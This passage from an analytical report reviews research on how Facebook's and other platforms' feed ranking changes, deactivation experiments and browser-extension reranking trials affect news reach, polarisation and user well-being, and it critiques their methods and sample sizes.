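Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, applied the method to visits that 136 news sites received from Facebook, with visits from Twitter as the comparison. Their six months of data include two ranking changes. Facebook demoted "engagement bait", such as pleas for likes, in December 2017 and introduced the MSI change in January 2018.

Publishers had feared the second change much more, but Chiou and Tucker found that it had no detectable effect on visits from Facebook. They estimate that visits fell by 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 19% fall to a 14% rise, and the estimate covers only the first two months. The study therefore rules out a collapse in the average site's visits from Facebook, but not a damaging loss. Hagey and Horwitz report much larger falls in total traffic at some sites in the first half of 2018, including 46%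 at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, but those figures have no comparison group.

Demoting engagement bait led to an estimated fall of 14%, which is only weakly significant. The false-date test is less reassuring than it looks, because visits from Facebook fell by an estimated 20% relative to Twitter between October and November 2017, before either change. Chiou and Tucker report no sign of an earlier trend because that drop wasn't statistically significant, but it is bigger than the one they attribute to Facebook.

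Visits to news sites measure reach, but Chiou and Tucker also try to gauge users' experience by counting how often people logged off. Logoffs fell by about 20% relative to Twitter after Facebook demoted engagement bait, which they interpret as a sign that people liked the feed better. The drop could equally mean that people found it harder to stop, and the estimate comes from just 12 monthly figures.

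Politics produced a more dramatic result. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, collected interactions with the Facebook pages of more than a thousand local American parties. Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, an interview with two of the researchers, gives the number of shares:

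| | January–June 2018 | January–June 2019 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican parties | 150,862 | 1,684,586 | 11.2 times |
| Democratic parties | 222,297 | 800,659 | 3.6 times |

Republican shares grew about three times as much as Democratic ones, although the Democratic parties posted more often. The researchers estimated that the shift happened in autumn 2018, using a changepoint model, which finds the point where one pattern in the data gives way to another.

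Meta called it "implausible" that its ranking was responsible, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. The company said MSI had reduced public content such as party posts, and that the timing of the surge matched a divisive election campaign. The election is a serious rival explanation, particularly as the surge came months after the January launch. But the same surge didn't appear on Twitter, where the parties were campaigning in the same election. The delay might also reflect the time local parties and their supporters took to adapt, or later changes to the ranking.

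Reuning said that without access to the algorithm, the researchers couldn't say what caused the shift. Even if the new ranking caused it, the study would only show that the ranking helped one party more than the other, since both were subject to it. The study also measures engagement, which doesn't show whether a local party's followers were better or worse off for sharing more of its posts.

### Which news gained

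An average effect near zero on news sites could hide gains for some sites and losses for others. Shaw, in *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, looked for such differences in Facebook's data on 35 popular American news outlets from January 2017 to January 2019. The outlets' reliability scores come mainly from a survey of the public, so they measure how much people trusted an outlet, which isn't quite the same as its accuracy.

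After the update, shares of less reliable outlets rose and shares of more reliable ones fell, each by roughly a fifth. The two groups had followed similar trends until then. A separate update at the same time, intended to favour trusted sources, appeared to hold back three of the least trusted outlets, but the others below the cutoff mostly gained.

Something unrelated to Facebook might have affected the news business in early 2018, so Shaw added a third comparison, which makes the method a triple difference. If less reliable outlets were becoming more popular in general, they should also have gained website visits and Google searches. They didn't, so the cause was probably on Facebook.

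Shaw's study is the most convincing outside study of MSI, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Shaw chose the cutoff between "reliable" and "unreliable" that best explained which outlets gained and lost, then measured the gains and losses on the same 35 outlets, which tends to exaggerate the difference. Less trusted outlets also gained more in a version of the analysis without the cutoff, which supports the finding.

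Shaw concludes that the update reduced "welfare", which here means how well informed the public is, on the assumption that a regulator cares about that. By this standard, someone who shares a dubious article may count as a loss even if she enjoys her friends' replies. The study uses data on engagement with news and doesn't measure how users felt.

### When there is no comparison group

Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, used a forecast instead of a comparison group. They obtained lists of the pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed, and collected 193 million posts from a sample of them. They fitted a statistical model to the political share of posts before January 2018 and projected it forward. In the first year after the update, the actual share was 15.5% higher than the projection. For example, if the projected share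 were 18%, the actual share would be about 21%.

The number of political posts hardly changed, so their share rose because there were fewer other posts. Zaman and colleagues suggest that Facebook filtered those other posts out of people's feeds, but their data can't show this because it covers what pages and groups published, not what Facebook displayed. A more natural reading is that pages about topics such as hobbies and entertainment published less than expected, perhaps because the new ranking gave them a smaller audience.

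If so, this is some of the best outside evidence that post writers responded to the change. Its weakness, as with any forecast, is that the model can't account for later events. The 2018 congressional elections and the 2020 presidential election could also have tilted the balance towards politics.

What users see can change a lot even when what pages publish barely changes, and this probably happened after Facebook began demoting news and civic content in 2021. Zaman and colleagues found that the number of political posts fell by only about half a percent, and judged that users would hardly have noticed. But *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) found that users' reactions to posts by 40 national news organisations fell by 78%, although the organisations had not cut back on posting. The two samples differ, since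 Zaman and colleagues studied political posts from all kinds of pages, but the most likely explanation is that Facebook showed the news organisations' posts to far fewer people.

Talaga and colleagues used 21 non-news pages, such as those of restaurant chains and sports leagues, as the comparison group. Reactions to the non-news pages' posts rose by 78% over the same period. For every 100 reactions at the start, news pages ended with 22 and non-news pages with 178. News pages therefore ended with 88% fewer reactions than if they had followed the same path as the non-news pages.

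That figure is probably too high. Demoting news frees space in the feed, and some of it may have gone to restaurants and sports leagues, which would mean the change affected the comparison group too. If non-news reactions would otherwise have stayed level, the effect on news is 78%. The effect is very large either way, and reactions to news picked up again when Meta ended the policy in January 2025, which makes an unrelated cause less likely.

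This study uses reactions as a proxy for visibility, so it also measures reach and engagement and can't settle whether users benefited. Hagey and Horwitz report that user surveys had prompted Facebook to reduce political content, so some people may have been glad to see less of it. Others lost news they wanted. Low-quality outlets lost the most reactions. Visits to a subset of the news outlets' websites stayed fairly stable, so many readers may have found the news without Facebook.

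### Using the same method to measure well-being

Difference-in-differences can be applied to survey answers as well as to clicks and shares. Facebook could have launched MSI in some countries before others, in random order, and surveyed people in all of them before and after. Because political parties and most publishers write mainly for readers in their own country, this design would also have captured much of their response to the change.

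This comparison would need a large survey because the estimate uses four averages, one for each group at each date, instead of two. That doubles the sample required in each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, Facebook would need about 12,500 people in each group at each date, compared with 6,300 per group in a simple experiment. If it surveyed the same people both times and their two answers had a correlation of 0.6, about 5,000 per group would be enough. Facebook surveyed 69,000 people to choose the weights, so a survey of this size should be feasible.

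The number of countries is a tighter limit. If an election lowers a whole country's mood by 0.1 SD, surveying more people there won't remove that error, so the company would need dozens of countries for such events to average out. It would also have to choose them at random. By September 2018 Facebook was using a different mix in 11 countries, with less emphasis on MSI and more on video. Metz's account suggests that the company picked them because of how MSI was affecting use there, which would make comparing them with other countries unreliable.

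Facebook would also have had to wait for the effects to appear. Local Republican pages didn't take off until the autumn after the launch, and the internal report on Europe's parties dates from April 2019. A two-month comparison would have ended before much of this happened.

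## Comparing with what happens when people stop using the service

The studies of Facebook's 2018 ranking change don't cover how users felt, but other researchers have measured how people feel when they stop using Facebook or Instagram. In a deactivation study, researchers pay randomly chosen users to switch off their accounts for a time, then compare their well-being with that of similar people who kept theirs. The result gives a rough idea of how much the whole service affects mood, which helps an evaluator judge how much one change to its feed could plausibly do, though it can't show whether a particular feed is good for people.

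### How a deactivation study works

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, describe an experiment from autumn 2018 that became the template for a much larger one. They published it in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. It went as follows:

1. They placed advertisements on Facebook, which 1.9 million users saw. The advertisements offered $30 for a study of "internet browsing" and didn't mention quitting Facebook, which might have attracted people who already wanted to leave.
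2. They surveyed participants on mood, politics and how they spent their time.
3. They asked each person for the smallest payment she would accept to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. A computer had already set an offer without knowing her answer. If the offer was higher than her price, she received the full offer for quitting.
4. Chance decided the offer, which was $102 for a third of people and nothing for almost everyone else. The researchers then compared only people whose price was below $102. That left 580 who were paid to quit and 1,081 who would have quit for the same money but didn't get the chance.
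5. They checked participants' public profile pages, about four times a day for those who were supposed to be off Facebook. Accounts in the paid group were inactive on 90% of checks, against 2% in the comparison group.
6. They repeated the survey after four weeks. Fewer than 2% of participants failed to finish it.

The bidding in step 3 gives people a reason to name their true price. If they ask for too much, they may miss an offer they would have liked, and if they ask for too little, they may have to quit Facebook for less than it is worth to them. But the method excluded the 39% of people who wanted $102 or more, so the results come from users who value Facebook less than average.

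Because some people logged back in, the researchers divided the difference in outcomes by the difference in time spent deactivated. An evaluator would use the same correction for a prompt that only some Instagram users follow. The correction is valid here only if the payment affected mood solely by getting people to quit. An unexpected $102 could also improve mood directly, though probably not for four weeks.

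### Four weeks without Facebook

Quitting improved an overall index of well-being by 0.09 SD. Life satisfaction rose by 0.12 SD, and anxiety, depression and happiness each improved by 0.08 to 0.10 SD. People's answers to daily text messages asking how they felt at that moment were also mostly more positive, but the differences were small and not significant.

Participants gained about an hour a day. They reported watching more television alone and seeing more of their friends and family. Their knowledge of the news was 0.19 standard deviations lower, and their political views were less polarised. One participant told the researchers, "I was way less stressed," while another "felt very cut off from people that I like". About 80% of those who quit said quitting had been good for them.

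Allcott and colleagues also tested the idea behind Facebook's ranking change, that active use is better for people than passive scrolling. If that were right, quitting should have helped passive users more, but its effect did not detectably differ between people who had mostly scrolled and people who had mostly interacted.

The experiment also shows that comparing heavy and light users can be misleading. In the survey taken before anyone quit, the same amount of Facebook use was associated with a well-being gap of about 0.23 SD, more than twice the effect the experiment found. Unhappiness may lead people to spend more time on Facebook, or something else in their lives may cause both.

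Self-reports can mislead too. Several weeks after the experiment, people who had quit reported using the Facebook app 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group, or 23% less. Among iPhone users who copied the figure from their phone's settings, the difference was 8% and not statistically significant.

### The 2020 election study

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a far larger scale before the 2020 American presidential election. Meta's researchers worked with unpaid outside academics, who had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

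Meta placed invitations at the top of adult users' feeds. Of the participants, 27% were then randomly assigned to receive $150 for staying off one platform for six weeks. The rest received $25 for staying off it for only the first week.

The comparison group also quit for a week, which meant that all participants had agreed to quit, gone through the same steps and knew they were in a deactivation study. If only one group had deactivated, its members would have known they were the ones being tested and might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. People who disliked the idea of quitting might also have dropped out of only that group.

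As a result, the experiment compares six weeks away with one week away instead of none. This probably makes little difference, because the comparison group returned on 30 September and the final survey, which opened on 4 November, asked about the previous four weeks. Their week off fell outside that period, although it could still have changed their habits.

The survey asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into an index. In the table, a positive number means that people felt better:

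| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Completed the final survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Effect on the combined index | +0.060 SD | +0.041 SD |
| Effect on happiness | +0.064 SD | +0.044 SD |
| Effect on depression | +0.039 SD | +0.026 SD |
| Effect on anxiety | +0.028 SD | +0.024 SD |
| Reduction in daily use of the app | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |

The 95% confidence interval for the Facebook effect runs from about 0.03 to 0.09 SD, so some benefit is likely. The Instagram effect is less certain. It was statistically significant before the researchers corrected for the 61 outcomes they had planned to test, most of them political, but not after.

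The average effect across both platforms and all three questions is equivalent to about 4 in 100 people moving up one step on the survey's scale, such as from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often", with no change in anyone else. Treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by an average of 0.27 SD, according to a review that Allcott and colleagues cite. The Facebook effect is 22% of that and the Instagram effect is 15%.

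Some groups may have gained more than others. Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 SD among women aged 18 to 24, while the estimates for older women and for men were less than half as large. On Facebook, people aged 35 and over gained more than younger users. The researchers had not specified these comparisons in advance, and the difference among the four age and gender groups on Instagram fell just short of statistical significance. The result for young women is consistent with other concerns about Instagram, but confirming it would require a new experiment with this group specified in advance.

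### The election and the substitutes

Both experiments took place just before American elections, when feeds may be unusually upsetting. In 2020, the comparison group's mood was 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations worse around the election than before it or in December. If political posts explained the benefit of quitting, the effect should be smaller in an ordinary month.

The evidence for an election effect is weak. Political content made up only about 6% of what people viewed on Facebook in 2020. More politically active participants seemed to gain somewhat more from quitting, but the difference was not significant, and people who followed many political pages gained no more than others. Still, ruling out an election effect would require a similar experiment at another time.

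What people do with the time they save also matters. Allcott and colleagues tracked phone use for about a quarter of participants. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. Participants in the 2018 study had reported spending the time offline instead, but phone records are more reliable than memory.

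The Instagram experiment therefore compares Instagram with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube, web browsing and other apps. If Instagram and TikTok each lowered a user's mood by 0.1 SD for every half hour of daily use, someone who replaced half an hour of Instagram with half an hour of TikTok would feel no different. A deactivation study would then find no effect even though both apps were harmful.

### Project Mercury and the problem of expectations

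Meta had also run its own deactivation study, Project Mercury. Outsiders know about it mainly from a court filing by lawyers for American school districts that are suing Meta and other companies. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020, and that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

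According to the filing, Meta then ended the project and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the answers. At least one employee disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another compared keeping the results quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that people who believed Facebook was bad for them had felt better when they stopped using it. Morris, in *Allegations against Meta*, quotes him as saying that this "doesn't show anything about the actual effect of using the platform". Legal Reader quotes him as saying that the study was a pilot to test whether its design could overcome these expectation effects. He said that it couldn't, and that Meta therefore did not continue.

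Expectations are a problem for all these experiments because people always know whether they have quit Facebook, so there can be no placebo group. Someone who has read for years that social media causes anxiety may notice her calm moments more during a week away. The effects are around 0.05 SD, so even a mild bias of this kind could account for much of the result.

But the pattern Stone described has another explanation. People who think Facebook is bad for them may be right, in which case they should feel better without it. In the 2018 experiment, people with a low opinion of Facebook beforehand were more likely to say that quitting had been good for them, which is compatible with either explanation. To separate the two, an experimenter could randomly assign participants to read an article before they quit, reporting either that quitting helps or that it makes little difference. If expectations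 drive the results, the first group should report larger benefits.

The published experiments offer some indirect evidence about whether expectations affected the results. In 2018, the effects were similar whether or not participants thought the researchers wanted to make Facebook look bad. This makes it less likely that participants were trying to please the researchers, but they could still have expected to feel better. In 2020, the benefit of leaving Facebook was concentrated among people over 35, which is hard to attribute to press coverage that has focused on the young. But the larger Instagram effect among young women is what such coverage would lead people to expect. Expectations may therefore have inflated the results, but Stone goes too far in concluding that the studies show nothing about Facebook's actual effect.

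Project Mercury adds little to the published evidence for now. When the allegations became public in November 2025, the underlying documents were not public and Meta had asked the court to strike them. Stone said the company objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal. The press accounts rely on extracts that the plaintiffs chose, and they omit the number of participants, the size of the effects and how Meta countered expectations. They also omit participants' ages, although the lawsuit is about harm to schoolchildren. The project matters more as part of a wider record of research that Meta did not publish.

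### Two readings of the smaller experiments

In dozens of smaller experiments, researchers have asked people to cut down on social media or give it up. Meta-analyses combine such studies by converting each result into standard deviations and averaging the results, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Two meta-analyses seem to conflict on whether cutting down helps.

The psychologist Chris Ferguson combined 27 studies in 2024 and concluded that the average effect was not statistically different from zero. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, combined 32 articles covering 5,544 people and found an improvement of 0.17 SD (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.27). They called this "only weak support" for restricting social media because the effect was small.

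Researchers disagree partly about which studies belong in the average. In After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, Zach Rausch and Jonathan Haidt, who argue that social media has damaged young people's mental health, criticised Ferguson's review. They pointed out that seven of its 27 studies had exposed people to social media rather than restricting it. Burnell and colleagues included only trials in which people cut down or quit. Rausch and Haidt also alleged errors in Ferguson's figures, and reported in After Babel that he had promised to correct the effect sizes where necessary. They acknowledged there a serious weakness in their own first reanalysis, which used simple averages that gave small studies as much weight as large ones and had no confidence intervals.

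The length of the break may also matter, since people who quit for a day or two may mostly feel deprived. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed Ferguson's data in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* and found a benefit of about 0.16 SD from breaks of at least a week, but none from shorter ones. This could plausibly explain why the reviews disagree, but Burnell and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the length of a break and its effect.

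The reviews' findings differ less than their conclusions suggest. An estimate that is "not different from zero" may be too imprecise to show a small benefit. The articles in Burnell and colleagues' review averaged about 170 people each, or 85 in each of two groups. A study of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.43 SD or larger, seven times the Facebook effect in the 2020 experiment. Small studies also tend to overestimate effects when journals prefer significant results, which could explain why their average is higher.

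The two Meta experiments had more than five times as many participants as all of Burnell and colleagues' trials combined. Weighting the results of that review and the 2020 Facebook experiment by their precision gives an average of about 0.07 SD. This average assumes they measured the same thing, which isn't quite true because the smaller trials include different services and kinds of restriction, but a small benefit is still the most reasonable reading of the evidence.

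That conclusion applies to adults. The trials in Burnell and colleagues' review all used students or other adults, with an average age of 23. Haidt and Rausch still include reduction experiments among seven lines of evidence in their case about adolescents in the World Happiness Report (2026). Britain's technology ministry has commissioned trials of restrictions for people aged 13 to 17, including a limit of 15 minutes a day. *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (DSIT, 2026), the report on those trials, is qualitative, so it can describe how teenagers found the restrictions but can't provide an effect size for that age group.

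### Using a product while wishing it did not exist

People in the 2018 experiment generally said that quitting Facebook had been good for them, yet they still wanted a lot of money to do it again. Four weeks away lowered the amount they wanted for another four weeks by at most 14%. An economist looking at that amount and a psychologist looking at the survey answers might reach opposite conclusions about whether Facebook benefits them.

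Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, offer an explanation that doesn't require anyone to be addicted or mistaken. A student may dislike TikTok but dislike being the only one without it even more. To test this, they asked American college students to put a price on a four-week break under three conditions, and told them that their answers could determine real payments and deactivations. The figures are averages for users of each app:

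| What would happen | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student quits | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student quits after other participating students at the university have been asked to quit for money | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students, including this one, quit | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In the third condition, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to quit. The most common reason they gave for still using the app was fear of missing out.

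The numbers can be broken down with a formula from the paper:

value of using it now = value of its existing at all − value of being left out

For the average TikTok user, the value of using it now is $55 and the value of its existence is −$24. The value of being without it while others use it must therefore be −$79, since −24 − (−79) = 55. A researcher who measured only the first value would conclude that TikTok is worth $55 a month to its users, but most of that amount would reflect how unpleasant it is to be without TikTok when everyone else has it.

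Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps to check whether the result just reflected a general dislike of technology companies or of seeing friends on their phones. Students wanted map apps to continue existing. The sample is a greater concern, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to take part in the deactivation study, and most of the final sample were women. Asked hypothetically, 57% of the Instagram users who were willing to take part preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who weren't. The exact dollar figures may not apply to users in general, but the preference is clearly not confined to volunteers.

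The students were also predicting how a campus without TikTok would feel, and they could be wrong. Allcott and colleagues' participants actually quit, but their friends stayed, so they were left out. Their well-being might have improved more if everyone had left together, or less if that had made their friends harder to reach.

This weakens the argument that people wouldn't keep using a feed that was bad for them. In the policy brief *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use its service. For instance, if a service stopped people without accounts from viewing posts, more of them might join and fewer members might leave, even if nobody enjoyed the posts more.

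### From quitting to a better feed

Someone who deactivates Instagram loses not only the ranking but also her friends' posts, the like counts, the advertisements and the notifications. The 2020 experiment therefore can't show how much of the 0.041 SD effect comes from the order of posts, and quitting could have an effect even if the ranking did no harm.

It is tempting to treat the effect of quitting as the most that a better feed could achieve, but it isn't a strict limit. Imagine that Facebook's benefits, such as news from friends, raise a user's well-being by 0.10 SD, while its harms, such as hostile arguments, lower it by 0.16. Assume that whatever she would do instead has no effect either way:

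| | Benefits | Harms | Total | Gain over the current feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current feed | +0.10 | −0.16 | −0.06 | |
| No Facebook | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| New feed with a tenth less harm | +0.10 | −0.144 | −0.044 | 0.016 |
| New feed with half the harm | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.02 | 0.08 |

The feed with half the harm is better for her than quitting because it keeps the benefits. A modest change is more likely to resemble the feed with a tenth less harm. Detecting a gain of 0.016 SD would take about 61,000 people in each group, compared with about 4,400 for the effect of quitting, according to the sample-size formula used for Instagram's like-count test.

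The deactivation studies are therefore most useful for checking whether a claimed effect is plausible. If a company reported that new ranking weights had improved users' mood by 0.2 SD, the gain would be more than three times what people got from leaving Facebook for five extra weeks. The claim could be true, but an evaluator should first look for unequal survey response, a very small sample or a question chosen after the results were known.

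A company could make the comparison more direct by adding a deactivation group to its own test. It would recruit people willing to quit, randomly assign them to the old feed, the new feed or a paid break, and give them all the same survey. If the new feed improved mood by 0.02 SD and the break improved it by 0.06, the company could say that the new feed had achieved a third of the benefit of leaving. Paying 4,400 people $150 each to quit would cost $660,000. Recruiting the roughly 39,000 people needed for each of the two feeds would cost more.

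## Testing alternative feeds with outside researchers

Deactivation studies can't show whether a different feed would be better for people. To test that, researchers have to change which posts people see and leave the rest of the service alone. Some outside researchers have worked with a platform that changed the feed for them. Others have recruited volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that can rearrange a web page before the user sees it.

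### The 2020 experiments with Meta

The collaboration that ran the 2020 deactivation study also altered people's feeds. According to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), the academics chose the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) describe one of these experiments in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* Some consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a feed with the newest posts first, while a comparison group kept the usual ranked feed. From late September to late December 2020, people with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources.

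Another experiment removed reshared posts, which Facebook's data scientists had blamed for much of the trouble with the 2018 ranking. It found that reshares amplified political news. But in their review of these experiments, Stray and colleagues report that neither removing reshares nor restoring chronological order had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

The main published results cover politics and platform use, so they don't settle whether people were more satisfied with one feed than the other. When Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about individual posts, people preferred those in the ranked feed only slightly, so a large difference in use needn't mean a large difference in satisfaction.

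### The dispute over the comparison feed

An experiment of this kind measures the difference between two feeds, and the company controls both. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranked feed around the 2020 election, some of them meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The published account of the experiment didn't mention these changes, although they altered the feed that the comparison group was using.

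Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta on views of news links and estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. They argued that the temporary changes could explain a considerable part of the ranked feed's advantage.

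A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes might have affected the comparison. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had about 59 among the same total number of posts. If the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's figure by 24% from election day onwards, or for 51 of the experiment's 91 days, the figure would have averaged about 68 without them. The ranked feed would then have had 32% fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological feed, instead of 41% fewer.

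Even that is uncertain, because the two studies defined "untrustworthy" differently and the 24% comes from a before-and-after comparison in a period when false claims about the election may also have been surging. The exact dates and effects of most of the emergency changes aren't public.

In reply, Meta said it had been open with the researchers about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News. The editor-in-chief of *Science*, which had published the experiment, added an editorial about the concerns but said no correction was warranted, according to Slashdot's *Science editors raise new doubts on Meta's claims it isn't polarizing*. Guess and colleagues had already written that a different ranking system might have given different results.

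That caveat is correct. The experiment is still a sound test of the feed Facebook ran that autumn, but it is weaker evidence about the feed Facebook runs in an ordinary year. An evaluator working with a platform should ask for a dated list of every ranking change made during the test. Otherwise a company could improve its feed during the study and change it back afterwards. Bagchi and colleagues also raise this risk.

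### How a browser extension changes a feed

With an extension, researchers don't need the platform to build or approve anything. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to the method, divides the work into capturing the feed, transforming it and adding any new elements to the page. On X, it goes like this:

1. A participant opens X in her browser, and the page asks X's servers for new posts.
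2. X's servers send back a batch. The extension intercepts it before the page can display it, and forwards it to the researchers' server.
3. Software on that server scores each post and puts the posts in a new order. In some experiments it also removes posts or adds others.
4. The extension passes the altered batch to X's own page code, which displays it as if it had come straight from X.
5. The extension logs what appears on the screen and how long the participant uses the page. It can also insert survey questions that look like posts.

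Two of the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested illustrate the scoring. Both use classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit, which estimate how far a post has qualities such as compassion, curiosity or respect. Averaging six of these gives a "bridging" score, which the simpler ranking uses on its own. The other ranking subtracts two more averages:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

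Persuasion here covers fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, among other things, and toxicity covers insults and threats. An invented post that tells a moving personal story and ends by insulting the other party might score 0.6 for bridging, 0.4 for persuasion and 0.6 for toxicity, for a total of 0.1. A calm question about a school budget, with scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, would total 0.4. The simpler ranking would put the story above the question, and the other would reverse that order.

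Scoring takes time, and people might use a feed less just because it is slow. The server in the same experiment therefore returned every batch after half a second, including unaltered batches for the comparison group. The total wait for most feeds was one to two seconds.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) showed that such changes could affect people's attitudes. Their extension moved hostile partisan posts lower in some participants' X feeds. Stray and colleagues report that after ten days, affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party, had shrunk by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. Ten days is too short to show whether the effect would last or whether people would keep using such a feed.

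### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was much larger and longer. Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three winners and added the two Jigsaw rankings. They then randomly assigned 9,386 American adults to one of these five rankings or to the platforms' ordinary feeds. The extension worked on Facebook, X and Reddit. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included a presidential election.

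The table gives each ranking's effect in standard deviations (SD). Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation | Experiences on the platforms | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts and comments up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved hostile ones down | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
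| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both parties' supporters | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

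The fall in polarisation is small. It includes a 1.5-point narrowing of the gap on the 100-point scale, which would undo about two and a half years of the long-run American trend. This narrowing is just short of statistical significance, though the change in the overall index is significant.

An index of people's experiences worsened slightly, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to −0.01 SD. It combined four questions about whether, in the previous two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. Because the index mixes good and bad experiences, the overall result can't show which changed.

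Two rankings, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, account for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that these rankings may have exposed people to upsetting news or pushed out posts they valued. Diverse Approval also replaced posts, but without a detectable decline, so replacement can't be the whole explanation. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team adds that it never did a proper round of user testing for the rankings. A company designing a feed for the same purpose could probably avoid some of the damage.

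Add News did best of the five on polarisation and worst on experiences, so a company could truthfully advertise the first result and leave out the second.

### Time spent, and a problem with the pooled figure

The published overall result is that active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants averaged only about three minutes a day on X in their desktop browsers, so the rise there is roughly 11%. The results for the separate rankings are less tidy:

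| Change in minutes per day | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Published overall result | −0.37 | +0.32 | −0.20 |
| Simple average of the five | −0.29 | +0.13 | −0.12 |

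The published overall figures are well above the simple averages, but match the paper's supplementary figures for the two bridging rankings alone to within 0.001 minutes. This is probably because the statistical model compares people only with others on the same schedule. The comparison group and the bridging rankings started in September, while the other three rankings started in October. If so, the rise of 0.32 minutes on X applies only to the two bridging rankings, and the average across all five is smaller.

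The survey results don't have this problem, since their overall figures are close to the simple averages. Stray and colleagues had also committed in advance to pooling the five rankings, so they didn't choose the method to suit the results. But a pooled figure shows only whether feeds like these help on average. Someone deciding whether to adopt Diverse Approval, which cut time on X by half a minute a day, needs the result for that ranking alone.

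### What the well-being result leaves possible

People answered the World Health Organization's five well-being questions, which ask how often in the past two weeks they had felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and found their days interesting. The supplement reports a pooled effect on well-being of −0.003 SD with a standard error of 0.019, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.040 to +0.034.

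This interval makes it unlikely that the feeds, as people received them, helped as much as quitting Facebook did in 2020 (0.060 SD). But ranking changes typically move broad outcomes by less than 0.05 SD, and the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.053 SD or more. The interval is still consistent with a gain of 0.03 SD or a loss of 0.04 SD.

Each ranking on its own had about 1,300 to 1,450 people, so those estimates are less precise. The interval for Challenging Stereotypes runs from −0.04 to +0.07, so that ranking could be slightly harmful or about as good for well-being as leaving Facebook.

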